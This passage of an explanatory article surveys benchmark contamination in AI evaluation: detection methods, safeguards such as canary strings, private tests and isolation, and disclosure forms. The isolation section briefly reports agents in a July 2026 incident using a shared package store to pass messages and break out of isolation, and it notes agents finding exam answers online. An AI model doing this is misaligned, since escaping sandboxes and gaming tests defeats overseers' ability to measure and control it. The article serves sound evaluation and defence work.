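Unlike the other methods, score comparisons estimate how many points a model gained from leakage. They can underestimate the gain if it spreads to the comparison questions, as it did in CleanScore's experiments.

### A test based on added context

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, examine single words of output instead of scores. They give a model the beginning of a document and ask for the next token, then ask again with excerpts from similar documents in the same dataset placed first. If the dataset is new to the model, the excerpts often help it guess correctly. If the model has memorised the document, it has less to learn from the excerpts, which may even disrupt its recall.

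The contamination score is the share of changed guesses that went from right to wrong. On a patent text from its training data, the small model Pythia 410M changed 11 guesses from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, for a score of 11/13, or 0.85. On a patent text from 2025, it changed 1 guess from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, for a score of 1/11, or 0.09.

Only about 10% of guesses change, so testing every position would waste most requests. The researchers instead test 16 positions per document, chosen from words the document shares with the excerpts. An audit of 100 documents then takes at most 3,200 requests.

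Across 11 open models, the method separated training datasets from newer ones with an average AUC of 0.952, compared with 0.599 for Min-K% Prob. As with WikiMIA, the unseen datasets are newer, which weakens the comparison. Predictable text could also distort the score, since the excerpts can only spoil a guess that was right to begin with. But predictability alone doesn't explain the result, because the average probability of the tokens, which measures little besides predictability, had an AUC of only 0.585 on the same task. Lau and colleagues also argue that a difference in topic would not easily explain why related text makes guesses worse.

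The method did not work well on commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and produced the right token at only about 1% of positions. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models continued the text, but datasets they had probably trained on scored about the same as datasets from 2026. Stronger models may guess so well without help that few guesses change. The method also needs an interface that lets the investigator write the start of the model's reply, which some companies no longer offer.

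### Signals that fade while the gain remains

Later training can hide a leak without removing its benefit. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on worked answers to a random half of the questions in six benchmarks. They then tested whether ten detectors could tell the two halves apart. Because the split was random, the detectors could not rely on differences in date or topic.

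The detector based on average token probability had an AUC of 0.755. After a short period of reinforcement learning on other problems, this fell to 0.613. The best detector, which assumes knowledge of what the training data are like, fell from 0.891 to 0.801. But the contaminated model still scored about 5 points higher than a clean model that had received the same reinforcement learning. (The paper's figure of 7 points compares it with a clean model that had received none.)

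In a second experiment, the researchers took models that could already reason well and contaminated them in the last step of training. The models' average scores rose by 3 to 12 points, but nearly all the detectors performed close to chance. The models had also become more confident on the unseen half of the questions, so there was little difference left to detect. Some of the rise may therefore be real learning from the worked answers.

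Later training does not always have this effect. Lau and colleagues tested five models before and after fine-tuning on instructions or preferences, and their method worked about as well afterwards for all but one. Their task was easier than that of Wang and colleagues, who had to tell apart questions from the same benchmark, because they were looking for whole datasets from pretraining and comparing them with newer material.

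### What can an investigator conclude?

A positive result from a well-controlled test is evidence of exposure, but it doesn't measure how much that exposure raised the score, which Singh treats as a separate question. The tiny p-values in the ordering test, for example, reflect only how confident we can be that the model trained on the file.

A negative result rules out only the kinds and amounts of exposure that the method would probably have caught. Oren and colleagues infer from their experiments with planted test sets that the public models they audited are unlikely to have been trained on most of the benchmarks more than 2 to 10 times. This inference applies to copies of the file, not to paraphrases, and assumes that the public models memorise at least as readily as the experimental model.

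A negative result is weak evidence that a model is clean if the detector misses most contaminated models. Suppose an investigator thinks, before testing, that there is a 30% chance that a model trained on ten copies of a benchmark and a 70% chance that it trained on none. The detector wrongly flags 5% of clean models. If it catches 80% of contaminated ones, a negative result lowers the 30% to about 8%. If it catches only 10% of them, a negative result lowers the 30% only to about 29%.

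A report that an audit found no leakage needs to describe the test it used. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends recording what material the audit looked for, what access it assumed, which examples the investigators used to calibrate the detector, how they analysed false positives, and the time between the benchmark's release and the model's training data cutoff.

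## Which safeguards close which routes?

Detectors miss many leaks, so evaluators also try to keep test information away from the system or design the scoring to reveal leaks. Each safeguard works against only some routes.

| Safeguard | Copied items | Leaked patterns | Leaked metric preferences | Answers found during the test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting data by source | Prevents copying within the developer's own data | Reduces | No effect | No effect | Anything the underlying model had already seen |
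| A second, unseen reference set | Reveals | Reveals, if it comes from other sources | No effect | Reveals, if it is not online | Patterns that both sets share |
| A metric unrelated to the one used in development | No effect | No effect | Reduces | No effect | Biases that both metrics share |
| Periodic human ratings | No effect | No effect | Reveals | No effect | Copies that look like good work |
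| A private test set | Prevents most | No effect | No effect | Keeps answers off the web | Public source material, and items sent to outside companies |
| Canary strings | Reduce | No effect | No effect | Help to reveal | Developers who don't filter for them |
| Encrypted releases | Reduce | No effect | No effect | Reduce | Anyone who decrypts and reposts the test |
| Refreshed questions | Prevents at first | No effect | No effect | Reduces at first | Old templates in new questions |
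| Network isolation and log review | No effect | No effect | No effect | Prevents most | Answers inside the test environment, and agents that break out |

### Splitting by source

Developers usually divide their data into one part for building a system, one for tuning it and one for the final score. This doesn't prevent leakage when closely related items end up in different parts. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, recommends removing duplicates first and then keeping each source in the same part as everything derived from it.

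*Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) tests an AI agent that converts Oracle database code to PostgreSQL. The researchers first split 1,833 pairs of Oracle and PostgreSQL code without grouping them. Of the 367 test pairs, 264 (72%) had the same PostgreSQL reference as a pair in another part of the split. Grouping the pairs by reference cut this to zero. The researchers could not also group them by documentation family, because that put 96% of the pairs in one group. Most documentation families in the new test set therefore still appear in the training set.

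The right way to group items is not always obvious. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes a model that predicts which lines of code programmers will delete. Its concordance, the share of pairs of lines it ranked correctly, was 0.83 when the researchers split the lines by file. It fell to about 0.75 when they split by directory or by the change that had added the lines, and to 0.72 when the model had to predict forward in time. Programmers often delete many lines at once, so training on some of those lines makes the rest much easier to predict.

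A stricter split between training and test data can also change what the score measures. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), a model sorted purchase records into categories. On one dataset, its accuracy was 43.8% with a random split, 40.4% with a split that kept identical items together, and 32.6% with one that kept each supplier's records together. The first drop comes from removing a leak, while the second comes partly from making the task harder, since the model must handle unfamiliar suppliers. The 40.4% figure may be more relevant to a company that always buys from the same suppliers.

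### Checking with new references, metrics and people

Splitting can't remove what a model saw before the developer obtained the model. A second reference set that nobody used in development can reveal such exposure. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this check in FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that publishes half of its questions and keeps the rest private. A model that does much better on the public half may have trained on it. If both halves follow the same template, though, a model that has learned the template will do well on both.

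A new reference set doesn't correct a metric's biases. An unrelated metric, a metric ensemble or a correction such as MINTADJUST can help, but all of them fail where the metrics share errors.

Human ratings are the better check, especially if evaluators collect them at intervals during development. A metric that keeps rising while the ratings stay flat or fall has stopped measuring quality. But ratings are expensive. Sculley and colleagues note that the voting site LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) needs a large, constant pool of voters, that its results depend on who votes, and that voting doesn't suit tasks that take an expert days to check. Evaluators also can't expect raters to notice that a good answer is a copy.

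### Private tests, canary strings and encryption

*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual language benchmark, keeps its test set private behind a public leaderboard and releases only examples that are not in the test. This prevents most direct copying, but outsiders can't check the questions or reproduce the scores. Keeping the test private also doesn't help if the questions came from public material. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) therefore advises benchmark designers to check whether their sources already appear in common training data.

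Testing can expose a private set, because evaluators must send the questions to the company that runs the model. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through web interfaces. Some companies let customers turn off storage of their prompts, but evaluators have to trust the company to honor that setting.

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that benchmark designers put in their files so that developers can filter out any document containing it. According to the blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, several leading models have reproduced such strings, including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. This shows that their training data included documents with the string, but those documents may have been discussions of a benchmark rather than the test itself. Google chooses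 not to filter by canary string. In a reply to the post, someone with direct knowledge of Gemini defended this choice, arguing that Google's search for the benchmark questions themselves is stronger because it also catches copies without the string. The two methods can be used together, which the same person would prefer.

*Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) proposes publishing test data in a password-protected archive with the password next to it. Anyone can still open the file, but a web crawler that collects plain text will not pick up its contents. The paper also recommends a licence that forbids derivative copies. Neither measure stops a developer who wants to train on the test data.

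*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious form of release, in which the publisher would run each question through a chosen model and release only the internal numbers that the model needs to start its answer. The answers would stay in plain text. To test other models, these numbers would have to be translated into each model's internal format, which is still largely a research problem. Keeping the questions secret may be harder. In an ordinary language model, the first layer's numbers for each token depend only on that token and its position, so someone with the same model could probably recover the question by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position.

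### Refreshed benchmarks

*LiveBench* regularly adds questions based on recent sources and withholds the newest ones. It also scores answers automatically without an LLM judge, which avoids preference leakage. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) collects programming problems with their release dates, so evaluators can test a model on problems published after its training data ended. One DeepSeek model's scores fell sharply on problems released after August 2023, just before the model's release, and GPT-4o's scores fell on problems released after its November 2023 cutoff. Both drops were mainly on problems from the website LeetCode.

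A drop like this could also mean that LeetCode's problems became harder. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* controls for difficulty by comparing each model with others whose training data ended after the latest problem. DeepSeek-V3 had a relative advantage of about 5 points on problems from before its cutoff, but the confidence interval ran from −1.3 to 11.5. The advantage was also larger when measured around dates in April and May 2024 than around the model's July cutoff, so the paper does not count it as a detection of leakage.

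A model may have seen leaked problems even if its scores don't drop after its training cutoff. In *Test of Time* (2025), researchers used o4-mini to rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 no longer showed a clear drop after their cutoffs. Evaluators who use a language model to write or reword questions could therefore see steady scores over time even if the original problems had leaked.

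New questions can also be harder for reasons unrelated to leakage. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models scored lower on medical cases published after their cutoffs than on the full set, by up to 3.99%. The researchers attribute this partly to contamination and partly to outdated medical knowledge, and the comparison can't separate the two.

Refreshing a benchmark also takes a lot of work. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), which tests programming in obscure languages, plans to add at least 40 private problems every six months, retest every model and never publish results for individual private problems. If a model solves half of 40 new problems, its score has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a small leak in the older problems would be hard to detect by comparing scores on the old and new problems.

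### Isolating the system during the test

Refreshing a benchmark does little against an agent that can search the web during the test. Wang and colleagues, who measured how often research agents find exam answers online, recommend isolated test environments, open search logs and controlled access to benchmarks. Evaluators can also put a canary string in the answer key, so a log shows when an agent has opened the key.

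Isolation has to cover everything that separate test runs share. In the July 2026 incident, according to Angulo and colleagues, the agents used a shared store of software packages to exchange messages and to get out of isolation. Isolation also doesn't help if a benchmark's published code reveals how to produce the answers, as OpenAI says happened in that case. Angulo and colleagues also recommend monitoring the network from outside the test, where the agent can't alter the record.

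### Joint decontamination

Evaluators can also remove leaked items from an existing test. *BenchChecker* (2026) compared success rates on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified before and after removing contaminated items. The difference fell from 42.5% for models released in 2023 to 5.2% for those released in 2025. The researchers attribute the drop to better generalisation, which fits the earlier formula, where stronger models gain less from the same leak.

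Removing leaked items is harder when several models take the test, because each may have seen different ones. Liu, Zeng and Wei (2026), in *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models*, developed a method for choosing one set of items that is fair to all of them:

1. The evaluator collects m calibration items that every model is known to have trained on.
2. For each model, a detector such as Min-K% Prob scores how familiar each calibration item and each candidate test item looks.
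3. If c calibration items look no more familiar than the candidate, the candidate's p-value for that model is (c + 1)/(m + 1).
4. The method takes the candidate's largest p-value across the models and keeps the candidate only if this value is low enough.

Suppose there are 99 calibration items. One looks as unfamiliar to model A as the candidate does, and 39 look as unfamiliar to model B as the candidate does. The p-values are 0.02 for model A and 0.40 for model B, giving a maximum of 0.40. Model B may well have trained on the candidate, so the method would probably drop it.

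With many models, the largest p-value is often high even for clean items, so a simple cutoff would discard most of them. The method therefore adjusts the cutoff, using the high values, which come mostly from contaminated items, to estimate how such items behave. With a target α of 10%, the method guarantees that, as the number of candidates becomes large, on average at most 10% of the chosen items appeared in any model's training data.

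Making a separate list for each model does not give this guarantee. In a simulation with four models and a 10% target, 37% of the items that appeared on all four lists were contaminated, compared with 4% of those chosen by the joint method.

The guarantee depends on three main assumptions. Contaminated candidates must look as familiar to the models as the calibration items do. High p-values must be at least as typical of contaminated items as of clean ones. The largest p-values of contaminated items must also follow a distribution with a convex shape. This last assumption may fail if developers have made some of the models unlearn particular items.

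The first assumption is the most worrying in practice. Liu and colleagues suggest taking calibration items from the training portions of public benchmarks, which developers often train on deliberately. If a model was trained on those items many times but on a leaked test item only once, the leaked item would look unfamiliar by comparison and could be mistaken for a clean one.

A weak detector does less harm to the guarantee, but it makes the method discard clean items. With 16 models and a 10% target, the method kept 94% of clean items in one experiment and 0.3% in another. Detectors also performed close to chance on the reasoning models that Wang and colleagues contaminated in the last step of training. Liu and colleagues tested open models that had just been fine-tuned on the leaked items for several passes, which should leave a clearer trace than a stray copy in pretraining. The method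 also needs token probabilities and covers only exact copies, not paraphrases or translations.

### Competitions with unseen data

Sculley and colleagues argue that no published, fixed benchmark can be safe from leakage. They propose treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over the internet. Under this rule, evaluations should work as competitions already do, with a steady supply of new tasks that all systems attempt at the same time, while each task is new to all of them.

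Three competitions guarded against leakage by using new problems or answers. In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins before laboratories had determined them. The AI Mathematical Olympiad had mathematicians write new problems. The Konwinski Prize, or K Prize, froze the entries and then collected new software bugs for them to fix. Organisers can also run the entries on their own computers without network access, so that the hidden test never leaves those computers.

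Once a competition ends, nobody can give its test to a later system under the same conditions, which makes progress over time harder to measure. Sculley and colleagues explicitly accept this loss of reproducibility. They would replace reproducible benchmarks with repeatable procedures, and they point out that many teams working on the same task at once provide a kind of immediate replication. However, they wrote the paper while working at Kaggle, which hosts such competitions. Another drawback is that companies that offer their models only through their own servers can't easily enter an offline contest.

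A competition can leak answers even when its data is new. In one Kaggle contest about detecting signals from space, the files' timestamps revealed the right answers because the organisers had processed the data in order of class. Artificial signals in the same contest had a slightly different numerical precision from the real background. Sculley and colleagues report both flaws and argue that large groups of competitors find such problems quickly.

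The K Prize shows how hard it is to interpret a contamination-free score on its own. Konwinski's *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (2025) reports that 616 teams entered the first round. The winner solved 7.5% of the problems, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*. By September 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97% (Vals AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Leakage alone can't explain a gap that large, because the contest favoured smaller open models, used different bugs and took place more than a year earlier. Hidden tests are still in use, for example in a 2026 competition described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1*, where agents play unfamiliar games, some of which the organisers keep secret.

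### Reporting which routes are still open

Since no evaluation closes every route, Angulo and colleagues propose publishing a short form with each score. It has four fields:

- **Strata:** the scores for each subgroup of test items.
- **Elicitation budget:** the software around the model, the number of attempts and the computation allowed.
- **Contamination controls:** one entry for each of the five types, marked controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable.
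- **Regeneration:** whether others can generate new items by the same procedure.

Evaluators can enter "unknown" on the form because outsiders usually can't inspect a closed model's training data. If a definite answer were required, honest evaluators would look worse than those who claimed more than they knew. An evaluator who enters "unknown" should say whether nobody outside the company could check, nobody did check, or the answer is confidential. Evaluators can still make false claims on the form, but readers can see when a claim is missing.

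Angulo and colleagues gave 41 documents to two coders who had not helped design the form, to see what evaluators already disclose. The 38 documents left after exclusions were developers' reports on their models, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. None addressed all five types of contamination. Only 5% fully reported controls against direct contamination, and 13% fully reported the elicitation budget.

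The two coders often disagreed. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement from 0 (chance level) to 1 (perfect), ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 over the eight items they coded. When one coder repeated some of the work, kappa between the two attempts was 0.84. Some of the low values are misleading, because kappa can be near zero when almost every entry is "absent". For derivative contamination, for example, kappa was 0.00 although the coders agreed on 79% of documents. But they agreed on only 45% of documents for strata and 55% for acquired contamination, often because they disagreed about whether the second category applied at all.

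An author settled the coders' disputes, and some of the percentages depend heavily on those decisions. The share of documents that fully reported controls against acquired contamination could range from 0% to 45%. The main finding, that no document covered all five types of contamination, would hold however the disputes were settled, because neither coder's entries would have given any document full marks on derivative contamination.

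### An example with 200 references

Suppose a company has a program that answers customers' letters. It also has 200 real replies written by 40 employees, five from each. An LLM judge sees the program's reply and an employee's reply to the same letter and picks the better one. The company wants to know how often the program would win against employees in general.

The evaluator first removes duplicates and then keeps each employee's replies together in one set, so that nobody's writing habits appear in more than one. An evaluator who also cuts the replies into shorter passages should do so after the split, as in *CHiPS* (2026), a study of authorship in Romanian texts.

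| Set | Employees | Replies | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 8 | 40 | Developers read them and give them to the program as examples |
| Tuning | 12 | 60 | A first judge compares versions of the program |
| Scoring | 20 | 100 | A second judge scores the final version once |

The second judge should come from a different model family than the first judge, the program and any model whose output the program trained on. It should see each pair in both orders. Because it reads the secret replies, the evaluator should run it on the company's own computers. The program needs no access to the web or to the company's archive of old replies. People compare 50 of the 100 pairs without knowing who wrote each reply. If they prefer the program's replies much less often than the judge does, the judge probably overrates the program's style.

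Suppose an evaluator waits until development ends, then scores an early version and the final version on both the tuning set and the scoring set. The early version wins 30% of comparisons on each set, and the final version wins 48% on the tuning set and 40% on the scoring set. The gain is 18 points on the tuning set and 10 on the scoring set, which suggests that 8 points came from fitting the tuning set. But if 40% of the verdicts changed between versions, the 8-point difference has a standard error of about 10 points, so two hundred references are enough to reveal a large leak but not a small one.

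Once developers have seen the result, they can use the 100 scoring replies only for tuning, and they need replies from other employees to score the next version. A method like the reusable holdout could let them reuse the set for scoring, but 100 replies allow very few safe queries.

The company's form would still have gaps. Customers may have posted some of the replies online, and the maker of the underlying model doesn't disclose its training data, so the entry for direct contamination is "unknown". If the employees borrowed wording from public help pages, derivative contamination is "not controlled". Temporal contamination doesn't apply because the letters don't ask for predictions. Acquired contamination doesn't apply either if the program has no tools or files to search. Distributional contamination stays "unknown" until someone changes the names and details in the letters and checks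 whether the program still performs as well.
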